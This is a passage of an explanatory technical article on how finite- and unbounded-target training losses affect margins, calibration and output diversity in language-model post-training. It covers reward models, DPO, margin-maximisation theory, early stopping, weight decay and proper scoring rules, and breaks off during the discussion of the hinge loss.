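# Finite-Target Losses, Margin Maximisation and Overconfidence in Language Models

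## Margins, confidence and post-training: the basic concepts

Developers of chat assistants train their language models partly on comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and marks A as better. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that A scores higher than B. Once A's score is clearly higher, training could stop adjusting the model on that example, or it could keep widening the gap.

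The loss function, the formula that turns a model's scores into one number for training to reduce, determines which of these happens. A finite-target loss is smallest at some finite gap, or stops pushing the gap wider once it reaches a certain size. An unbounded-target loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so if the labels are consistent it has no finite optimum. This difference could matter a good deal for the finished model, because the same scores determine how confident it is in an answer and how much its answers vary from one attempt to the next. Whether a loss has a finite optimum follows from its formula, but whether that optimum is also a correct probability depends on how someone chose the target. If a finished model turns out overconfident or repetitive, the cause may be the loss or the training data.

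### From scores to probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter.

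The margin is such a difference: the score of the preferred answer minus the score of a competing one. When A and B are the only candidates, the margin $m = z_A - z_B$ fixes the probabilities completely:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} = \sigma(m)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that takes any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The standard loss for language models is cross-entropy. For an example with one correct answer, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that answer. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

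| Margin of A over B | Probability of A | Odds, A to B | Cross-entropy if the label is A | Cross-entropy if the label is B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 55 to 1 | 0.018 | 4.018 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 22,000 to 1 | 0.00005 | 10.00005 |

When the margin increases from 4 to 10, the probability of A rises by less than two percentage points, which someone reading the model's answers would hardly notice, but the odds of A rise about 400-fold. The loss on an example labelled A is already tiny and shrinks further, while the loss on an example labelled B rises from about 4 to about 10.

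The probability that corresponds to a margin depends on the number of rivals and their scores. A lead of 4 gives a probability of 0.982 against a single rival, but only 0.35 against a hundred rivals that each trail by 4. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a ten-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.9 has a probability of only 0.35. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The "score" in a margin can be a token's logit, the log-probability of a whole response, or a number from a separate model that grades responses, and a margin of 4 means something different in each case.

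### The stages of post-training

After pretraining, a model has learned only to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Given a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy instead of answering, as Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Post-training is all later training, which Lambert divides into three stages.

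Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, but computed only on the response tokens. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format. Preference training comes next and works on whole responses, including rejected ones, which give the model examples of what to avoid that supervised fine-tuning lacks. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

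Post-training recipes vary a lot. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose methods were reused for ChatGPT, used around 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning on human preferences. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek changed the order for its reasoning model R1, with a large round of reinforcement learning before the main supervised fine-tuning and a second round after it. The developers of several newer models first trained specialist models. By Lambert's count, there were nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and the developers then trained one final model to match the specialists' probabilities on text that the final model generated. The plain sequence is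 still the usual textbook picture, and *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting which data went into post-training, gives the typical recipe as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (a form of preference training) and reinforcement learning.

### Preferences, rewards and the reference model

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The labels can come from people, another AI model or an automatic checker. Comparing responses is easier than scoring them. Hardly anyone can tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1, as Zhao remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), but many people can pick the better of two. But a comparison gives less information than a score. If a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat, the label doesn't show how much they valued the caution or whether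 they would have liked an even longer answer. The source of the rejected responses also matters, because obviously bad ones teach only coarse distinctions and near-copies of the chosen response produce noisy labels.

A reward model turns such pairs into scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward $r$, for a prompt and response together. Its training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results. The model assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is the sigmoid of the difference in reward:

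$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

This is the curve from the table above with rewards in place of logits. A reward gap of 1 gives a predicted 73% probability that the rater chooses A, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. This is not the probability that A is true, and two false answers can have a wide reward gap.

To fit the reward model, the developer minimises $-\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs, which is cross-entropy with the rater's choice as the label. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary for every prompt. A reward of 3 on one question and 2 on another doesn't mean the first answer is better. Zhao also states that the formula is a convenient approximation. Real labels reflect the raters' instructions, expertise, tiredness and disagreements about values, and a single number per response can't represent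 all of that.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts probability towards the high scorers. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, however. It is least reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on, which is where a language model can end up if training moves it far enough. Developers therefore keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage (usually the result of supervised fine-tuning), and charge a price for moving away from it. Training then maximises

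$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) takes the responses that the model now generates and averages how much higher their log-probability is under $\pi$ than under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference model split its probability evenly between two answers and the trained model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price: a large $\beta$ keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward.

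Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses another margin, measured relative to the reference model. DPO trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its log-ratio margin is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. For example, the reference model might give the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, and training might change these to −39 and −41. The preferred response has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the log-ratio margin is 4, although the plain difference between the two is now only 2. The log-ratio margin would also be 4 if the log-probabilities had fallen to −42 and −44, so it does not show whether the preferred response became more likely.

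### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should turn out correct, to use the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Formally, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds the frequency of being right, and underconfident where it falls short. No finite test contains enough predictions at exactly 0.813 to check that value, so researchers sort predictions into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, weights the gap in each of $M$ bins by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

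$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are their accuracy and average confidence. An invented test of 100 questions might come out like this:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Fraction right | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
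| 0.7 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.080 |
| **All** | **100** | | | | **ECE = 0.145** |

The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. The ECE counts both as error, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.145 alone whether the model's confidence is too low or too high.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn about two weaknesses of the measure, both of which the table can illustrate. First, the result depends on the bins. Pooling the first two rows into one wide bin lowers the ECE to 0.105 without any change in the model, because their opposite errors partly cancel. Second, a model can achieve a low ECE with uninformative confidence scores. The model got 71 answers right overall, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.71 would reduce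 its ECE to zero, but those scores would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can be accurate without being calibrated, and the reverse is also possible.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Calculating ECE requires a confidence figure for each answer, and there are several ways to get one from a language model. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. A developer with access to the model's probabilities can look up the probability of that answer, say 0.9. A user can ask the model how sure it is and might get the reply "70%". Or someone can ask the question ten times and, if the answer is "Canberra" eight times, use 80% as the confidence figure. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the research on confidence into these same three kinds.

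Token or sequence probability is the kind of confidence that training losses act on directly. For a one-token answer, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test, researchers can use the token's probability as it is. Longer answers have lower probabilities simply because they are longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root of the probability of an answer with $T$ tokens. For the ten-token answer above, this changes 0.35 back to 0.9.

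Confidence stated in words is part of the text that the model generates, so the model may produce the tokens "60% sure" with a probability of 0.99. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists two ways of getting stated confidence from a model, which can either give a figure together with its answer or rate an answer it is given.

Measuring confidence by agreement across samples assumes that a confident model gives consistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly. In effect, it estimates the total probability of an answer over all its wordings, whereas a sequence probability covers only one wording. High agreement doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time.

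Researchers disagree somewhat about which kind of confidence deserves priority. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) favours probabilities in principle, because they come directly from the model's learned distribution and don't depend on its ability to report on itself. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue, in effect, that users see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and on signals such as hedging or refusing to answer. Good calibration in one kind doesn't guarantee good calibration in another, so a claim that a model is overconfident is incomplete unless the kind is specified.

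### Output diversity

Output diversity is the spread of a model's outputs over the answers it could give to the same prompt. One measure is entropy, $H = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, which *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) presents as the starting point for judging uncertainty from samples. Raw entropy counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so researchers often group answers by meaning first. If a model is asked for a story and chooses among four plots with equal probability, the entropy over plots is 1.39. If one plot has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.17. This kind of concentration on a few of the many possible answers is called mode collapse.

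A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds how often it is right, so overconfidence can arise only where answers can be right or wrong. Low diversity is a narrow choice among answers that may all be acceptable, and it can also occur on tasks with no right or wrong answer, such as writing a poem.

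## Where each training loss stops pushing

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. It usually does this by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a single example with one labelled answer and one rival, let the margin $m$ be the labelled answer's score minus the rival's. If the derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is negative, a wider margin gives a lower loss, so the step pushes the margin wider. If the derivative is zero, the example has no effect on the step, and if it is positive, the step pushes the margin down.

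Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, list six losses from the older literature on classification and show how each can serve for preference training. In terms of $m$ they look like this:

| Loss | Formula | Derivative | Smallest at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | $-1/(1+e^{m})$ | no finite margin |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | $-e^{-m}$ | no finite margin |
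| Savage | $1/(1+e^{m})^2$ | $-2e^{m}/(1+e^{m})^3$ | no finite margin |
| Hinge | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | $-1$ below 1, then $0$ | every margin from 1 up |
| Truncated quadratic | $\max(0,\,1-m)^2$ | $-2(1-m)$ below 1, then $0$ | every margin from 1 up |
| Squared | $(m-1)^2$ | $2(m-1)$ | exactly 1 |

The logistic loss is cross-entropy with two candidates. Its derivative is minus the probability the model assigns to the rival. That probability shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero. The next table shows the strength of the push (minus the derivative) at four margins. A negative number means a push towards a smaller margin.

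| Loss | $m=-5$ | $m=0$ | $m=5$ | $m=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Exponential | 148 | 1 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| Savage | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.000089 | 0.000000004 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated quadratic | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 12 | 2 | −8 | −18 |

The logistic loss always pushes the margin up, although the push is about 11,000 times weaker at a margin of 10 than at 0. Suppose training could move the margin directly, at a speed equal to the push. Then $dm/dt = 1/(1+e^m)$, and a margin that starts at 0 obeys $m + e^m = t + 1$. It reaches 5 at time 152 and 10 at about time 22,000. Each further unit takes roughly 2.7 times as long as the one before, so the margin grows about as fast as the logarithm of training time. Under the squared loss, the same calculation gives $m = 1 - e^{-2t}$, so the margin comes within 1% of its target of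 1 by time 2.3 and never passes it.

### Bounded losses, caps and targets

The Savage loss never exceeds 1, however wrong the model is. This is useful when some labels are mistakes. At a margin of −5 its push is only 0.013, against 0.993 for the logistic loss, so a few wrongly labelled examples can't dominate training. It's easy to confuse this with a finite target. The bound applies to examples that the model gets badly wrong, and on examples it gets right the curve keeps falling towards zero, so the optimum is still at infinity. Tang and colleagues accordingly group Savage with the logistic and exponential losses. (They also describe it as convex, which can't be correct, since a convex curve with an upper bound has to be flat.)

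The hinge and truncated quadratic losses stop pushing an example's margin up once it reaches 1, but they don't push it back down if it goes higher. Because all examples share the same weights, a step that widens the margin on one example can also widen it on others that are already past 1. This one-sided cap therefore doesn't guarantee a small margin.

The squared loss is smallest at a margin of 1 and rises equally in both directions. Margins of 7 and −5 therefore both have a loss of 36, although the first answer is clearly right and the second clearly wrong. Label smoothing also penalises margins both above and below a target, which depends on the amount of smoothing.

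The threshold of 1 is arbitrary because it depends on the scale of the scores. If a developer multiplies the scores by 0.1 before computing the hinge loss, the loss keeps pushing until the original margin reaches 10. For two candidates with ordinary logits, a margin of 10 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.99995, so a finite target can be too high to make much practical difference.

### Margin maximisation

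A real model has to fit many examples with one set of weights. The simplest case is a linear classifier, which takes a list of numbers $x$ (the input's features), multiplies each by its weight in $w$, and adds the results to get the score $w \cdot x$. The sign of the score gives the predicted class, $+1$ or $-1$. The margin on an example with label $y$ is $y\,(w \cdot x)$. The data are separable if some choice of $w$ makes every margin positive.

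On separable data the logistic loss has no finite optimum. If the weights classify every example correctly, doubling them doubles every margin and so lowers the loss on every example, however large the weights already are.

This leaves open where the weights go as they grow. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after $t$ steps they are

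$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\ln t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of $w$ grows as the logarithm of time, and its direction settles on that of $\hat{w}$. This is the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. An older method, the support vector machine, looks for this boundary explicitly. Nothing in the logistic loss mentions the distance to the boundary, which is why researchers speak of an implicit bias of gradient descent.

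The bias arises because an example's push falls off exponentially with its margin. An example with a margin of 10 has a push about 22,000 times stronger than one with a margin of 20. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary account for nearly all of each step, and the boundary turns until it is as far from them as possible.

The weights turn toward the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Soudry and colleagues showed that the training loss falls as $1/t$, while the shortfall from the maximum margin (measured at a fixed weight length) falls only as $1/\ln t$. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss shrinks by a factor of about 1,000 but the shortfall only halves. In *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*, Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021) explain that dividing each gradient by the current loss, which keeps the updates from shrinking as the loss falls, reduces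 the shortfall as $1/t$. They also proved a rate of about $1/t^2$ for a version with momentum. The $1/\ln t$ rate is therefore partly a property of plain gradient descent with a fixed step size.

An infinite optimum doesn't always lead to the maximum-margin direction. Soudry and colleagues mention follow-up work on losses whose tails fall as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. Under such losses, the weights still grow without limit, but in a different direction. The direction also depends on the optimiser. Like gradient descent, Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, reached zero training error on their small test dataset, but it didn't converge to the same boundary. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the theory to a family of optimisers that includes sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient component. Each of these still increases a margin,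 but with a different measure of weight length.

### Direction and scale

Much of the confusion about margin maximisation comes from failing to separate the length of a weight vector from its direction. Increasing the length makes the model more confident without changing which answer it ranks first. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top answer a probability of 0.67. Multiplying all three by 3 raises that probability to 0.95 and leaves the ranking unchanged. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) splits the logits into a magnitude and a direction, and points out that increasing the magnitude alone lowers the cross-entropy on a correctly classified training example.

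Rotating the weight vector $w$ without changing its length can change the model's answers. It can also raise confidence on some inputs and lower it on others, but only up to a limit, because $w \cdot x$ can't exceed the length of $w$ times the length of $x$. Only increasing the length of $w$ raises that limit, and this raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose a classifier gets a new input wrong with a margin of −0.5, giving the wrong answer a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.97. With weights ten times as long, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.993 and the loss rises to 5.0.

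Both effects appear in an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, who trained an image classifier without regularisation (extra terms or rules that restrain the weights) on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and the validation images are held back from training.

| Epoch | Length of last-layer weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
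|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 100 | 16.5 | 0.03 | 1.2% | 0.55 | 10.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation error fell by more than a quarter while the validation loss more than doubled. The network changed in many ways during training, so we can't attribute the whole drop in error to a better boundary. The theory does predict the rising loss. If the final boundary misclassifies even one validation example, the loss on that example grows with the length of the weights, so the validation loss grows at least as fast as $\ln t$. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) checked this by measuring the loss separately on correctly classified and misclassified test images. The rise in average loss late in training came entirely from the misclassified images, while the loss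 on the others kept falling.

Soudry and colleagues conclude that a rising validation loss doesn't mean the model is getting worse, and recommend watching the error rate instead. Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where test error dropped from 29% to 27% while the log loss got worse. They describe this as trading good probabilities for better accuracy. The two readings are compatible because the extra scale does harm only if people use the model's confidence, not just its top answer.

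Some evidence suggests that growth in logit scale can even interfere with learning. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on arithmetic tasks such as addition modulo 113. After the networks reached 100% accuracy on the training examples, the gradient pointed largely in the direction that only scales up the logits. Removing that component from each update made the networks learn to solve unseen examples much sooner. The models were tiny and the tasks artificial, but the intervention separates the effect of scaling up the logits from the effect of the rest of the update.

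### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the theory to homogeneous deep networks. A network is homogeneous of order $L$ if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$. Many standard networks with $L$ layers have this property once the constant "bias" terms are removed. Lyu and Li assume that the network has already reached 100% training accuracy. From then on, the normalised margin (the smallest margin on any training example, divided by the weight length to the power $L$) tends to rise, and the weight length grows as $(\ln t)^{1/L}$. Because the output grows as the $L$-th power of the weights, the margin still grows roughly as $\ln t$, as in the linear case.

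The result about direction is weaker than for linear classifiers. The weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but that direction may not have the largest margin. In an experiment on MNIST handwritten digits, Lyu and Li increased the learning rate as the loss shrank. The training loss fell below $10^{-800}$ within 9,000 epochs, which implies margins above 1,800. The learning-rate schedule therefore strongly affects how far the scale grows.

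Most modern networks aren't homogeneous. In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) relaxed the condition enough to include networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. They proved that once the training loss falls below a threshold, which depends on how far the network is from homogeneous, the weights still grow without limit and converge in direction. Their theorem covers the exponential loss with two classes, a very different setting from post-training a chat assistant. *Position* (2026), an essay on how to do machine-learning research, treats margin maximisation in complex models as a prediction to test by tracking normalised margins after a model has fitted its training data.

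### When the optimum stays finite

All of these results assume separable data. Now suppose that the same pair of answers appears many times and that raters disagree, with a share $q$ of the labels favouring A. Writing $m$ for A's score minus B's, the average logistic loss is

$$q\ln(1+e^{-m}) + (1-q)\ln(1+e^{m})$$

The derivative of the average logistic loss on a pair is $\sigma(m) - q$, where $q$ is the fraction of labels favouring A. It is zero at $m = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, so the best margin is 1.39 if 80 of 100 labels favour A and 4.6 if 99 do. The best margin goes to infinity only when the labels are unanimous.

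Conflicting labels limit the margins only if the model can't tell the conflicting examples apart. If two prompts differ by a word and have opposite labels, a small model may have to compromise between them, but a large one can learn both labels and then widen both margins. Lyu and Li point out that good image classifiers can fit even random labels, so noisy labels alone don't limit the margins of a model with enough capacity to memorise them.

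Disagreement in one part of the data doesn't stop margins from growing on the rest either. In *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved that, for linear classifiers, every dataset splits into two parts. In one part, any weight change that raises the margin on some examples lowers it on others, and the we ​​ights that affect this part converge to a finite optimum. The remaining examples are separable, and the weights grow as $\ln t$ in the directions that don't affect the conflicting part. A model can therefore have sensible margins on disputed questions while its margins on undisputed ones keep growing.

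Ordinary text has the same mixture. In a large collection of text, the same context often recurs with different continuations. "She is excellent at her role as a" may precede "doctor" in one place and "lawyer" in another, but never "run". If "doctor" follows three times as often as "lawyer", gradient descent brings the difference between their logits towards $\ln 3$, about 1.1, while the margin of both words over "run" grows without limit. Thrampoulidis (2024) proved this in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* for a model in which only the last layer is trained, provided that the layer has enough capacity to fit the data.

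By the same reasoning, fine-tuning data are more exposed to this problem than pretraining data. If a prompt appears once, with one response, almost every context in that response has only one continuation, so no conflicting example keeps the optimal margin finite. The same is true of a preference pair that only one rater has labelled.

Even then, the infinite optimum matters only if training runs long enough to move towards it. Telgarsky (2022), in *Stochastic linear optimization never overfits with quadratically-bounded losses on general data*, ran 400 steps of gradient descent 100 times on the same simple data, with the squared loss and with the logistic loss. The squared loss had a finite optimum and the logistic loss an infinite one, but in both cases the weights first moved towards fairly good solutions with a small norm and took a long time to turn towards the optimum. If a fine-tuning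 run passes over its data only a few times, the choice between a finite and an infinite target may have less effect than the formulas suggest. The choice would matter more with a high learning rate or many passes over the data.

Computer arithmetic also imposes a kind of finite cap, though an unintended one. Prieto and colleagues explain that in the common 32-bit number format, adding anything smaller than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves the 1 unchanged. With a single competing answer, this happens at a margin of about 16. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer's logit. In their experiments, this could halt learning before the networks had made any progress on unseen examples.

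### Early stopping and weight decay

Developers have long used early stopping and weight decay to limit weight growth, whatever the loss. Early stopping ends training before the loss has converged. Weight decay penalises long weight vectors, for example by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of $w$. This penalty gives the logistic loss a finite optimum even on separable data.

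Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, worked out what early stopping does for calibration in a case where the true probabilities are known. The features follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and each label is a random draw from a true logistic model with weights $w^*$. The labels are noisy, so even someone who knew $w^*$ would predict many of them wrongly. But the model is overparameterised, with at least as many independent features as training examples, so it can fit every training label anyway. Their measure of calibration error is stricter than ECE:

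$$C(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,p(w;x) - P(y=1 \mid x)\,\big|^2$$

It compares the model's probability with the true probability for each input separately, so a model can't score well by giving every answer the same average confidence.

Gradient descent with a well-chosen stopping time is provably calibrated: its calibration error $C$ goes to zero as the number of training examples grows. Without stopping, the calibration error stays above a positive constant and the logistic loss on new data goes to infinity. The negative result holds for any weights that grow without limit while their direction settles, whatever that direction is. Even weights that point exactly along $w^*$ would be badly calibrated at infinite length, because every predicted probability would become 0 or 1 while the true ones lie in between.

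Long training also hurts accuracy in this setting. For a class of these problems in which only a few features matter, Wu and colleagues showed that any classifier that fits all the training labels needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, the error rate kept falling long after the training loss was tiny. Label noise probably explains the difference. Nearly all CIFAR-10 labels are correct, so fitting every one does little harm, whereas in Wu and colleagues' model a fixed share of the labels is misleading however much data there is. Preference labels, on which raters often disagree, are probably closer to the noisy case.

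The stopping time in the proof depends on $w^*$, which nobody knows in practice, so the theorem describes what ideal tuning could achieve. A developer would have to choose when to stop using held-out data. In this setting the calibration error is at most half the excess logistic loss (how far the loss on new data is above the lowest possible), so validation loss is a reasonable signal for stopping when the probabilities matter. Soudry and colleagues' advice to ignore validation loss suits developers who care only about the error rate.

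Wu and colleagues also compared early stopping with weight decay. If training stops after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the matching decay strength is $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. The two resulting weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart, and the early-stopped one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the other. For one weight and one example with its feature equal to 1, we can calculate both margins directly:

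| Training time $\eta t$ | Margin when training stops | Matching decay $\lambda$ | Margin at the optimum with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 0.01 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.001 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 7.2 |

Training ten times longer adds about 2.3 to the margin, and cutting weight decay to a tenth adds about 2. Early stopping and weight decay can each keep the margin moderate, but unlike a hinge or squared loss, neither sets a target for each example. They restrain the weights as a whole, so margins can still be very large on easy examples and small on hard ones.

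In practice, weight decay helps calibration. Guo and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with less of it were worse calibrated, and that adding more kept improving calibration well past the amount that gave the best accuracy. A developer who tunes weight decay for accuracy alone will therefore tend to choose too little for good calibration. Changing the loss can also keep the weights small. *Cut your Losses with Squentropy* (2023) found that adding a squared penalty on the wrong answers' logits to cross-entropy kept the last layer's weights much smaller throughout training than cross-entropy alone.

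A model whose loss has a finite optimum can still be overconfident. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) argues that logistic regression gives overconfident predictions even when it has far more examples than weights, and includes a simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 features. A model that small can't fit every noisy label, so its weights converge to finite values, but it still fits some of the noise. This tends to make the weight vector longer than the true one and the predicted probabilities too extreme.

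## When a finite score is also a correct probability

A finite optimum keeps a margin from growing without end, but the optimal margin can still correspond to the wrong probability. Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. A calibrated model of these raters gives A a probability of 0.7. The logistic, squared and hinge losses all have a finite optimum here because the labels conflict. We can recover 0.7 from the optimal margin under the logistic or squared loss, but not under the hinge loss.

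### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is a loss computed from a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $y$, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The rule is proper if nobody can lower their expected loss by stating anything other than the true probability $q$. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025), which concerns training with a penalty on long weight vectors, uses this condition:

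$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ell(q,y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\ell(p,y)\big] \quad \text{for every } p$$

Cross-entropy, or log loss, meets the condition. Its expected value is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, with derivative

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

This derivative is negative below $q$, zero at $q$ and positive above it, so the expected loss has its only minimum at the true probability. The Brier loss, $(y-p)^2$, has expected value $q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2$ with derivative $2(p-q)$, so its expected value also has its only minimum at $q$.

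The absolute error $|y-p|$ isn't proper. With $q=0.7$, its expected value is $0.7-0.4p$, which is lowest at $p=1$ rather than at $p=0.7$. For any $q$ other than $0.5$, a forecaster minimises the expected error by reporting 0 or 1.

| Stated probability ($q=0.7$) | Log loss | Brier loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | **0.611** | **0.210** | 0.420 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.340 |
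| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.294 | 0.304 |

Log loss penalises overconfidence much more heavily than Brier loss does. If the true probability is 0.7, predicting 0.99 instead of 0.7 more than doubles the expected log loss but raises the expected Brier loss by only 40%.

For a language model, the outcome is the next token. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that cross-entropy equals the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 70% of the texts on some subject repeat a myth, the loss is lowest when the model assigns the myth a probability of 0.7. A proper loss therefore gives correct probabilities of being right only if the training data represent the task.

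### The hinge loss and the lost probability

Let $m$ again be A's score minus B's. With 70% of labels favouring A, the average hinge loss for margins between −1 and 1 is

$$0.7(1-m)+0.3(1+m)=1-0.4m$$

The loss falls to 0.6 at $m=1$. Beyond that, only the labels favouring B contribute, so the loss rises. If 99% of labels favour A, the formula becomes $1-0.98m$, but the minimum is still at $m=1$, so the best margin shows which answer is more likely but not how likely it is.

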